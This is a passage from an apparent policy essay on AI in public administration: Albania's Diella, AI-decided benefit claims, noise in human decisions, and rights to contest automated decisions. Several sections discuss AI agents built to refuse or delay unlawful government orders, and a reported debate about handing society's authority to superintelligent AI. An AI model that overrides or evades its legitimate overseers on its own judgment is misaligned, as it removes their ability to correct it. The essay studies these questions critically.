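Voters must also be able to tell that something is going wrong. If the system that decides benefit claims also compiles the statistics on them and drafts the evaluation, the public depends on that system for any evidence that it should be dropped. Some effects also remain after the public decides to stop using it. An agency can pay back a wrongly withheld benefit with interest, but it cannot undo an eviction caused by the missed payments.

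By these standards, a legislature could reasonably let an AI calculate allowances if the agency kept enough trained staff and outsiders could inspect the results. It should be far more reluctant to give an AI control of the police or the electoral register, because taking back that control might require the police or the register.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a government with a software "minister" called Diella, which was supposed to free public procurement from corruption. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that the national agency for the information society had built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The American law professor Michael Livermore writes in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, an essay in The Regulatory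 Review, that the plan was for Diella to select the winners of all supplier contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year.

The government now describes a more modest plan. In a speech published in November 2026 in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the state was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. According to the accompanying government summary, technology will support every step, but people will still make the decisions. Diella is to use more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on each company, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. It is also to oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

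How much officials decide depends on what "oversee" means. A specification that only one company can meet settles the contract before anyone bids. Officials still decide if Diella only warns them about such specifications, but if it writes the specifications and scores the bids, the person who signs the award at the end decides very little.

The timetable is unclear too. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of the autumn of the following year for using AI in procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice that appeared by September 2026. A month later, the minister promised a start within the autumn, according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama announced a second assistant, Gjoni,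 in November. Fourteen months after Diella became a minister, the government was still describing its work on tenders as a plan for the future.

The presidential decree that appointed the government made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running Diella. But this is responsibility for a system as a whole, the kind Tasioulas thinks designers have. A company that loses a tender because of a slanted specification needs to know which official approved the specification, and the decree does not help with that.

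Software also does not remove the people who might be corrupt. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. The allegations may prove false, but they show that someone who wanted to steer contracts would now look to the system's developers for help. Rama's own figures also weaken the case for an AI minister, because negotiated procedures without open competition fell from 31 percent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year, before the new system existed.

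For now, Albania could abandon Diella fairly easily. That may change if ministries come to rely on the central purchasing body and lose staff who know how to run a tender. Livermore considers procurement one of the more defensible uses of algorithms, given Albania's problem with corruption, but warns that even neutral criteria can entrench a governing coalition. Local officials sometimes use contracts to bring a new community into politics or to build alliances against those in power, and an algorithm may not distinguish this from favours to relatives. People can reasonably disagree about how much of this political use of contracts deserves protection.

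### Officials who can refuse, delay or leak

Livermore worries more about what rulers can do between elections. In his essay for The Regulatory Review, he argues that liberal democracies depend on friction. When officials think an order is wrong, they object, ask for reasons and carry it out slowly, which protects citizens from hasty or tyrannical decisions. He reserves the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions staffed by people, and calls a state without such internal resistance an "algoarchy". Isolated workers who click "approve" would not provide that resistance, because they have nobody to argue with. Lazar and Cuéllar also warn that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton".

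In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of several hundred supporters of President Nixon's opponent to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. An obedient AI system could have begun investigating all of them the same afternoon, and no one could have testified about it later.

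This argument conflicts with Walzer's, because an unelected official who blocks an elected government's lawful policy is also overruling the voters. Resistance can also serve bad ends. For years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, local officials in the American South obstructed the ruling. The two arguments are easiest to reconcile when officials delay a decision instead of vetoing it. Asking for a written order, resigning or informing parliament forces a minister to defend the policy in public and leaves the final decision to voters. Refusing outright is easier to justify when the order is illegal or, like Nixon's, would damage the elections through which voters rule.

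### How often people actually refuse

Human officials often comply. In 1940 the German occupiers required Dutch civil servants to sign a form stating whether they were Jewish, and nearly all did. Staff in the childcare benefits affair also followed instructions, even when they sensed that something was wrong.

The argument can hold even if most officials aren't brave. Suppose an abuse requires 300 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. But officials watch one another, and fear or habit can silence a whole office, so the true figure may be much lower. One refusal also achieves little if a colleague takes over the task. Still, a ruler who needs many people can never be sure that all of them will keep quiet.

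Three hundred copies of the same AI model, given the same instructions, are likely to respond in much the same way, so using more copies adds little protection. This uniformity can also work in the public's favour. If the model reliably refuses a certain kind of order, every copy refuses, and the ruler cannot find a more willing one.

### Software that refuses unlawful orders

In "Law-Following AI" (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, whoever gives the instruction. They warn that the alternative is "AI henchmen", agents that serve their user loyally and have no regard for the law. They are especially concerned about agents that exercise government power, and think the state should deploy only those that follow the law.

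Some laws suit this approach well. Since 1998 American law has forbidden the president and White House staff to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, and tax employees who receive such a request must report it. Developers could train an agent to refuse and report these requests. But a careful ruler would avoid naming anyone and ask for audits of people who gave money to certain organisations. A human official who reads the newspapers might recognise the purpose of the order. An agent could too, but only if the agency gave it enough context, and the person giving the order may control what context it gets.

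The harder problem is who decides what is unlawful. For much of the childcare affair, the Council of State's judges accepted the all-or-nothing approach, so an agent that followed the law as the courts read it would have demanded that parents repay the full sum. A government with a majority can also change the law, and its lawyers can reinterpret it. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that several brutal interrogation methods were not torture, and an agent that relied on official advice would have accepted that conclusion.

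The developer could instead train the agent to refuse orders that are legal but deeply unjust. That would have helped the Dutch parents, but it would also let a private company decide which lawful policies a state may carry out. Walzer's objection to philosophers applies to companies too.

A more modest design would have the agent pause any order that is probably unlawful and refer it to a court or another body outside the government's control, so that the agent could delay the order but not have the final say. Legislatures would have to protect this arrangement, because a minister who can replace the model overnight can also remove its ability to refuse, more quickly and with less attention than dismissing thousands of officials would attract. Requiring an outside body to approve changes to the model, and publishing those changes, would restore some of the friction that Livermore values.

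### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents reason much as people do about self-driving cars. They consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over authority once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person.

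The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse, which is close to Walzer's position. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

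Anthropic's rivals presented themselves as defenders of human agency without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted "people to have the agency over the future". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common in AI safety circles to expect a handover, though not everyone there welcomed it.

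Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning because they repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

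Accounts differ on how fully Amodei addressed his earlier remarks. Castro writes that Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he did not address the remarks.

Amodei mainly distinguished governing from completing tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accepted that some uses may need to slow down or stop, for instance to give people time to adapt to job losses. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", so the two men agree on the principle.

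In public services the distinction is hard to apply. Deciding a benefit claim from start to finish is a task, and so is deciding each of a million others. Together these decisions are the policy that citizens experience, as Lipsky argued about caseworkers' routines. The Agentic State proposal would have AI agents run much of public administration. A government that followed it could automate most of its dealings with citizens one task at a time, without ever deciding to let AI govern.

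The term "human control" also doesn't specify which humans have control. If one minister commands all the AI agents that decide benefit claims, the agents are fully under human control, but no official can refuse the minister's orders.

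## The case that machines treat people more fairly than officials do

The officials who might refuse a minister's unlawful order also decide ordinary claims, and they often decide similar claims differently. Defenders of automation see this as a serious injustice. If a mother's benefit depends on which caseworker opens her file, the decision reflects the caseworker as much as her circumstances. A program that gave everyone in her position the same answer might come closer to the human measure than the officials it replaced.

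### How much officials disagree

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide unwanted variation between decisions into three kinds. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when one caseworker refuses 20 percent of claims and a colleague refuses 40 percent of similar ones. Pattern noise is a difference in how officials respond to particular cases. Two caseworkers may refuse the same share of claims, but one is stricter with the self-employed and the other with students. Occasion noise is variation in one person's decisions. A caseworker might decide the same file differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon.

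The book draws on a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Differences in the judges' overall severity (level noise) contributed as much to the disagreement as differences in how they responded to particular cases (pattern noise). Each judge saw each case only once, so some of the apparent pattern noise may have been occasion noise, which is variation in the same judge's decisions from one occasion to another.

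Real cases show similar gaps. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. In 2011 TRAC, a research group at Syracuse University, found that approval rates among the fifteen busiest disability judges in one office of the American social security service ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Such offices generally assign cases in rotation, so differences between claimants are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported in 2016 that asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had accepted the previous one.

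These figures do not show which judges were right. But if one judge grants nearly everything that a colleague in the same building refuses, at least one of them must often be wrong.

A program of fixed rules has none of this noise if it receives the same facts about people in the same situation. But if two caseworkers disagree about whether a couple "lives together" and enter different answers on the form, the program can reach different decisions about the same couple. Language models can also add noise of their own when a claimant words her letter differently.

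Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, add tiredness, poor memory and racial bias to the list of human failings, and note that groups often exaggerate their members' errors. They cite research estimating that a program could reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42 percent without increasing crime. That figure comes from simulated decisions on past cases, not from results in a court. Coglianese and Lai also mention the Bay of Pigs invasion and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, though they do not claim that AI would have prevented either. Those were one-off decisions, so they are a poor guide to benefit claims, which agencies decide by the million and can use to test a program.

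### Judging a decision by its result

In "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), Volokh argues that people should assess an AI judge by its opinions and ignore how it produced them. In his test, a panel of experts would read opinions by the AI and by human judges without knowing who wrote which. The AI would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as well as an average judge's. It would not need to understand the law or care about the parties. If good judging takes compassion, Volokh expects the panel to mark down opinions that lack it.

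Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, makes a broader version of this argument in *How to Think About AI* (2025). He distinguishes "process-thinkers", who ask whether a machine can do what a surgeon or a lawyer does, from "outcome-thinkers", who ask what people wanted from the surgeon or lawyer, which was good health or an end to a dispute. Susskind had earlier cited the backlog of around 100 million cases in Brazil's courts as a reason not to compare machines with an ideal judge. For many people the realistic alternative is a judgment years from now, or none. Delay matters in benefits offices too. Some Dutch parents waited eighteen months for a ruling on their objections, and a correct answer within a day would have helped them a great deal, whether it came from an official or a machine.

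Judging by outcomes works best when the claimant mainly wants the money, and less well when she also wants somebody to answer for an accusation. Volokh's test has a different weakness, which is that the panel can tell whether an opinion is convincing but not whether the reasons in it produced the result. A language model could therefore pass by giving convincing reasons that played no part in its decision, which Tasioulas calls fool's gold.

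### Huq's alternative to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq considers only decisions that states make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data to predict well. That includes welfare decisions but excludes many trials. He tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: greater accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to decide each case individually and for good reasons, and harm to society at large. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He also finds the contrast between human and machine decisions less sharp than it looks, because people design and train the machine and the dispute is therefore about when people take part in the decision.

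Huq would instead give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" as the usual remedy for unfair procedure, invasion of privacy and discrimination. Statisticians call a forecast well calibrated if events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Calibration alone would be a weak protection. If one claimant in ten has made an error, a program that gives every claimant a 10 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but can't help identify who made the errors. The right would also have to require that the system distinguish accurately between claimants.

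With that addition, Huq's proposal has a clear advantage. A right to a human decision might only guarantee a claimant the disability judge who refuses nine people in ten. Huq also describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people decide where to look, and it found far fewer of the pipes.

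But nobody can tell from a single letter whether a system is well calibrated. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Even if the system had an excellent record across thousands of applicants, Taylor would still have been refused. A right based on statistics suits regulators and groups of claimants who can obtain the data, but people like Taylor also need a quick way to correct factual errors.

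### Automation and administrative law

*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) argues that American agencies could automate their decisions and still satisfy the courts under existing law. Agencies must give reasons, but judges have never demanded complete transparency. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. An agency could similarly describe its algorithm and the algorithm's goal, and show that it meets that goal at least as well as the existing process. Coglianese thinks automation might even strengthen democratic control, because someone has to state a learning algorithm's goal with mathematical precision, whereas thousands of officials can depart from what a statute requires.

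The comparison with a thermometer holds when there is something independent to measure. An agency can check a forecast of whether a restaurant will fail its inspection by inspecting the restaurant. It has no independent way to check whether a debt is unreasonably harsh, so it would have to compare the program with its own officials. Officials disagree with one another, and even when they agree, they may all be wrong. A program that demanded full repayment would have looked extremely accurate if tested against Dutch recovery decisions from before 2019.

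Coglianese's point about precision also applies less now that agencies can instruct a language model in ordinary prose. An instruction to "consider hardship" is as vague for the model as it is for a caseworker.

Coglianese concedes that an automated state may lack empathy. American courts decide how much of a hearing someone is owed by weighing that person's interest, the risk of error and the government's costs. Automation could do well on that test, which gives no weight to being listened to. He would therefore have courts consider a right to human empathy, while still letting machines decide. Automation might free staff to provide it. According to one study he cites, American federal employees spend only 2 percent of their time, less than an hour a week, communicating with people outside their agencies.

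However, listening would help little unless the employee could also add new facts to the file and order a new decision, which the Dutch tax staff had no power to do. An agency might also keep the savings from automation instead of hiring people to listen.

### The Agentic State

The most ambitious plans for automation come from people who have run digital governments. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), led by Estonia's former chief information officer, Luukas Ilves, predicts a change in public administration as large as the invention of modern bureaucracy in the nineteenth century. The paper appeared in May 2025. A longer version followed in October, with more than 20 contributors and twelve functions of government instead of ten, according to ComplexDiscovery's piece of the same title.

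In the plan by Ilves and colleagues, a citizen would tell an agent what she needs and the agent would find the services. Someone whose house had been damaged in a storm could ask for help once, and the agent would file the insurance claim, apply for relief money and arrange an inspection. Governments already bundle services around events such as a birth, but Ilves and colleagues point out that these bundles fail people in unusual situations. Their example is a single mother without citizenship who gives birth away from home, has nowhere secure to live and needs urgent medical care. Agents could combine services for her in a way that no designer had prepared.

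In the back office, AI agents would receive targets and work out how to meet them. One agent might have to approve 90 percent of building permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate rules. Another might have to process routine benefit claims with more than 97 percent accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. Civil servants would set the targets, supervise the agents, and handle high-value decisions and the most complex or novel cases.

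An agency that decides a million claims with 97 percent accuracy still makes 30,000 mistakes. An AI agent can refer an unusual case to a person only if it detects that the case is unusual. A quota for approvals also rewards approving claims, just as the Dutch tax service's savings target rewarded fraud checks.

The plan also weakens the argument from noise, because Ilves and colleagues want a state that is "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic". Personalisation may suit the mother giving birth far from home, but consistency was the main reason to think machines fairer than officials. An agent could adapt its tone and advice to each person while applying the same conditions to everyone. If it also varies who gets what, the agency has to show that it would apply the same reasons to the next claimant.

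Ilves and colleagues leave open whether people should have an absolute right to deal with a human. They suggest the right might come with a longer wait or a cost, so that overuse does not make automated services unviable. A fee would fall hardest on people who cannot manage the automated service, and they are often the poorest. A somewhat longer wait seems easier to defend, unless the claimant is relying on the decision to pay rent.

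### What governments had built by late 2026

Estonia's work on an agentic state is still mostly preparatory, although the Tallinn Digital Summit's conference publicity, *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?*, presents the country as already building one. Parliament gave €10.98 million to the national AI programme in a supplementary budget in 2026. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project, running from May 2026 to April 2028, to work out how public bodies can check whom an AI agent represents and what it may do. The project is due to test one complete service process. In late October 2026 the authority had not announced a date for consulting suppliers.

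Estonia is also preparing identities for AI agents that act for citizens. The Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026) announced the plan in June. The first proposal would have let people and companies register several agents each, but the government narrowed this to one agent per individual. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports warnings that the register could create security risks and miss its goals. Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. The agents would submit citizens' applications but would not decide them. Coglianese wrote in 2021 that Estonia was exploring an automated judge for small claims, but the Estonian justice ministry said the following year that it had no such project.

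In September 2026 the lower house of Austria's parliament voted to allow fully automated decisions and benefits that people receive without applying (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The models for this change include a family allowance that already works this way. The US Government Publishing Office opened its collection of official documents to AI agents in January 2026, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). In Ukraine, the then deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov said he wanted a single voice message to be enough to obtain a service (Defense One, 2025). None of this yet amounts to agents deciding benefit claims across a whole country, so it is still only a prediction that such a state would be fair.

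### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose the law grants a housing benefit to anyone who earns less than €20,000. A program learns from old files that tenants of one estate nearly always qualify and other applicants seldom do, so it starts deciding by address. It may be right in 95 cases out of 100. The program is not applying the law, though someone who cares about outcomes and looks only at that figure would be satisfied. It will make mistakes as soon as better-paid tenants move in. A poor applicant from another street cannot overturn a refusal by proving her income, because the program did not consider it.

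In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on, and cannot uphold it because a better reason was available. Coglianese's legal argument is therefore weaker for decisions about entitlement, since evidence that a program is usually right does not show that its decisions rest on lawful grounds. His argument is stronger where the law itself calls for a forecast, for instance to decide which factories to inspect first.

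People who favour judging by results can improve their test. An agency could copy thousands of files and change one fact in each. If the applicant's income rises above €20,000, the answer should change, and if only her address changes, it should not. The program in the example would fail. A system that passed such tests across a wide range of cases, including unusual ones, would be following the law in every way that anyone can observe. This check is much harder to run on a caseworker, who may recognise the file and will know that someone is watching. The objection is therefore decisive against a single accuracy figure, but much weaker against thorough testing.

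### One system, the same mistakes

In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misjudges. An employer who rejects a good candidate for a silly reason leaves her free to apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same program, they may all reject her for the same silly reason, which can shut her out of a whole area of life. Better testing of each decision would not remove this problem, which can arise even if the program satisfies the usual statistical measures of fairness.

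Suppose five housing offices each wrongly refuse 10 percent of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use one system and make the same errors, the chance is one in ten. The table shows the results if 100,000 eligible people apply to all five offices. In the middle row, a shared prejudice makes all five offices refuse the same 5 percent of applicants, and their other errors are independent.

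| How the offices err | Wrong refusals in total | People refused at least once | People refused by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50,000 | about 41,000 | 1 |
| Half through a shared prejudice | 50,000 | about 27,500 | about 5,000 |
| One shared system | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Every row has the same number of wrong refusals, so an agency that reports only its error rate would see no difference. Many people are refused when offices decide independently, but nearly all of them eventually find a home. A single system causes most people no problem but leaves a tenth without a home.

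The middle row matters because officials' decisions are rarely independent of one another. Officials attend the same training, read the same newspapers and follow the same instructions. Even a modest shared prejudice leaves thousands of people with no office that will accept them. A single work instruction can have the same effect as a single program, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

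Creel and Hellman's objection also assumes that people can apply elsewhere. It applies to jobs, loans and housing, where one acceptance is enough. A claimant usually has only one benefits agency, and there a 10 percent error rate hurts 10 percent of first-time claimants whether or not the errors are independent. Noise might still help her if she has the energy to apply again and gets a different caseworker.

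One remedy is to break up the pattern, for instance by using several systems or adding some randomness to borderline decisions. This seems sensible for jobs, but for benefits it would bring back the noise that automation was supposed to remove, and a state can hardly justify refusing someone who qualifies because of a random draw. It would be better to have an independent official review refusals.

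The main reply to Creel and Hellman is that an agency can correct a single system once for everybody. Coglianese and Lai argue that changing a common algorithm may be easier than retraining many people. An agency that has kept its records can also run the corrected program on old cases and find everyone it wronged, which is impossible when the decisions were made by caseworkers who no longer remember why they refused someone. Australia had to do something similar after Robodebt. In May 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts, many of which it could identify because the same faulty averaging had produced them.

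But Robodebt had by then been running for about four years, and Michigan's MiDAS made false accusations for almost two. Someone has to notice an error before anyone can fix it, and a shared system removes one of the ways people notice, because offices that use the same system always agree. When four offices accept an applicant and a fifth refuses her, the disagreement suggests a mistake. The Rotterdam court's rulings against the all-or-nothing approach gave Dutch lawyers the same kind of evidence.

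An agency could replace that signal by having trained officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. With 300 cases, they would almost certainly discover an error that affects one claimant in ten. If the error affects one in a thousand, the chance that the sample contains at least one such case is 26 percent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). Claimants with rare circumstances would therefore depend on someone taking their complaints seriously, or on an agency that deliberately looks for cases like theirs.

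## The case for strong rights to contest whoever decides

A complaint helps a claimant with rare circumstances only if somebody has to answer it and can change the decision. On one view, this power to challenge a decision matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. Caseworkers also misread files and follow bad instructions, so a right to contest protects claimants from officials as well as from software. It is cheaper than a right to a human decision, because an agency can use software to decide claims and have people review only the disputed ones.

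### Due process for automated decisions

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away their liberty or property, and property can include a government benefit. American proposals at the time relied mainly on audits and impact assessments of whole systems, and Kaminski and Urban want an individual right as well. An audit may show that a system wrongly refuses 3 percent of applicants, but an applicant can't learn from it whether she is one of them.

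Kaminski and Urban sort such rights into four types, based on two choices lawmakers make. Lawmakers can fix the details in advance or leave them to whoever later interprets the law. They can also grant only a procedure, or add rules on when the challenger should win. European data protection law grants a right to contest certain automated decisions but hardly explains how. The American law on credit card bills is much more precise. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles. The company may not try to collect the disputed sum in the meantime.

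The ban on collecting the money may be the most useful part for people on benefits. Under such a law, Dutch parents in the childcare benefits affair would not have had to repay anything while waiting for a ruling on their objections.

### One refused housing benefit

Suppose a housing benefit is open to anyone who earns less than €20,000 a year. An agency's program refuses a cleaner because its records list her income as €21,400. She actually earns €18,900, and a woman with the same name earned the other €2,500.

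The cleaner learns from an explanation that her recorded income is above the limit. She may spot the mistake if the letter gives the figure, but if it says only that she earns too much, she may assume that the agency knows best. Either way, the explanation does not oblige anyone to look at her payslips. Dignum, Michael and colleagues likewise hold in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that contesting a decision takes more than an explanation.

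With recourse, she learns how to get a different answer next time, in this case by lowering her recorded income by more than €1,400. She could work fewer hours and qualify next year, but that would leave her poorer. This advice is useful when the refusal is right, for example because she has not yet registered at her new address, but it does not correct a wrong refusal.

If she can contest the decision, she can see which records the agency used, send her payslips to someone who must respond, and get a new decision that takes effect from the date she applied. If the benefit is €250 a month and the correction takes four months, the agency owes her €1,000 in arrears, which she could never get through recourse. But she has to do the work of challenging the refusal, and she gains nothing if it was correct.

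Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make the same distinction between recourse, which concerns a future decision, and contestability, which concerns a past one. They distinguish both from justifying the use of a system as a whole, which is a job for experts. They point out that recourse assumes the two sides are cooperating, whereas someone who contests a decision is the agency's opponent. The agency may prefer that she never finds the error, so it should not be the only one to choose what she sees.

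### When a decision counts as wrong

To overturn a decision, a claimant needs an agreed standard for what makes it wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives formal definitions for decisions that depend on something the decision-maker cannot observe, such as whether a student cheated.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a claimant hid income. The "normatively correct" decision is to accuse her only if she did. The agency cannot see whether she did, so it estimates the probability that someone with her features hid income, and accuses her if the estimate is above a threshold, say 90 percent. The "epistemically correct" decision is the one the agency would reach if it knew the true probability for people with her features. Its actual decision may differ because the model estimates the probability badly or because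 the agency has recorded her features wrongly.

An innocent woman's file may therefore look like a fraudster's. Accusing her is then epistemically correct, because the evidence points to fraud, but normatively wrong, because she is innocent. If the true probability of fraud is 60 percent and the model estimates 95 percent, the accusation is epistemically wrong even if she did hide the money.

Freiesleben and his co-authors identify three kinds of evidence that, by an agency's own standards, should make it reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence that a fact was wrong, like the cleaner's income. If the corrected figure changes the program's result, the agency can defend the old decision only by doubting its own program. To find such errors, people need to see the data the agency holds on them and try the program with other values.

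People should also be able to submit facts the program didn't use, such as the drafts and handwritten notes of a student accused of cheating. According to a proof in the paper, using more evidence does not increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the model's probabilities are accurate. This holds only when people are accused if the probability of wrongdoing is above 50 percent. An agency that sets the threshold at 90 percent will drop a case if new evidence lowers the probability from 92 to 89 percent, even though the claimant probably did hide income. Dropping the case adds to the expected number of errors, but the agency's own threshold requires it.

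The last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would accuse the claimant and 30 would clear her. If accusing her is correct, 30 of the models are wrong about her, and if it is not, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of misjudging her. Freiesleben and colleagues want agencies to disclose this disagreement to the person concerned. The 30 percent figure is not the chance that this accusation is mistaken, because it includes models that would wrongly clear her. Still, if a different arbitrary choice would have cleared her, the agency should look more closely at her case.

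The usual tools for explaining AI decisions provide weaker evidence. They may show, for instance, that the program would not have accused someone with a nearly identical file. If both people should get the same answer, the program is wrong about one of them, but not necessarily about the person it accused.

These definitions take the agency's aims and threshold for granted. The claimant can argue that she does not meet the 90 percent standard, but not that the standard is too low. The definitions also work better for accusations and forecasts than for questions such as whether a debt is unreasonably harsh, where new evidence has no hidden fact to reveal.

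### How far counterfactuals help

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the result, for example that she would have qualified with an income below €20,000. Agencies can produce such explanations cheaply without revealing how the program works, and most people understand them. Huang and Grote ask whether these explanations also give people a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. To start a review, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error. A nearly identical file with a different result might meet that standard, though it would not justify reversing the decision.

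The main difficulty is that many counterfactuals are true at once, and the agency may send a useless one. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To contest this, he needed to know whether a better test score would have got him an interview. Learning that more work experience would also have got him one would not have helped. An employer could even choose the counterfactuals that make it look best, which Huang and Grote, following earlier work, call "explanation hacking".

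Checking every suspicious combination of features soon takes a lot of work. A program might treat an applicant worse only if she is both foreign and a single parent, so testing each feature separately would miss it. Three yes-or-no features give seven combinations to change, and ten give 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1).

People may also fail to recognise useful evidence when they get it. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's program rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the forecast seems sensible. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. To challenge the forecast, he has to know this and see that it matters. For a plain clerical error like the cleaner's, it is easier to show people their records and ask whether the details are correct.

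Huang and Grote therefore propose that people put their own questions to the program. People would have to be limited to a certain number of questions, because unlimited questions could expose other people's data or let someone copy the program. A caseworker who knew the system and earlier disputes would help people choose what to ask. This help would reduce the savings from automation, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

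### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026) turns this idea into a legal right to evidence in *Beyond Explanation*. A challenge can fail in five ways: the person may not learn the reason for a decision, may be unable to check it, may have nowhere to take evidence, may face reviewers with no clear standards, or may win and see nothing corrected. Stewart concentrates on the second and thinks current laws and research deal mostly with the first.

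Under this proposal, someone would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test copy of the program version that decided her case. She could submit up to 50 altered files and see the results, but not the program's inner workings. In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. That gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. A dishonest organisation could make the test copy behave better than the real program, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks. For fraud detection, only licensed representatives would have access, since fraudsters could learn from the results.

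Stewart supports the proposal with data from 168 legal disputes. In the finished cases, people with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it in one of 11. Stewart does not claim that access caused the success, because lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove and may drop those where the evidence proves weak. The classification weakens the comparison further, because in borderline cases Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases usually can. The tables are also inconsistent about whether 11 or 13 of the finished cases lacked access.

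Four people received detailed explanations but had no access to evidence, and all four lost. That fits Stewart's argument, but four cases are far too few to establish it.

### When an official has the final say

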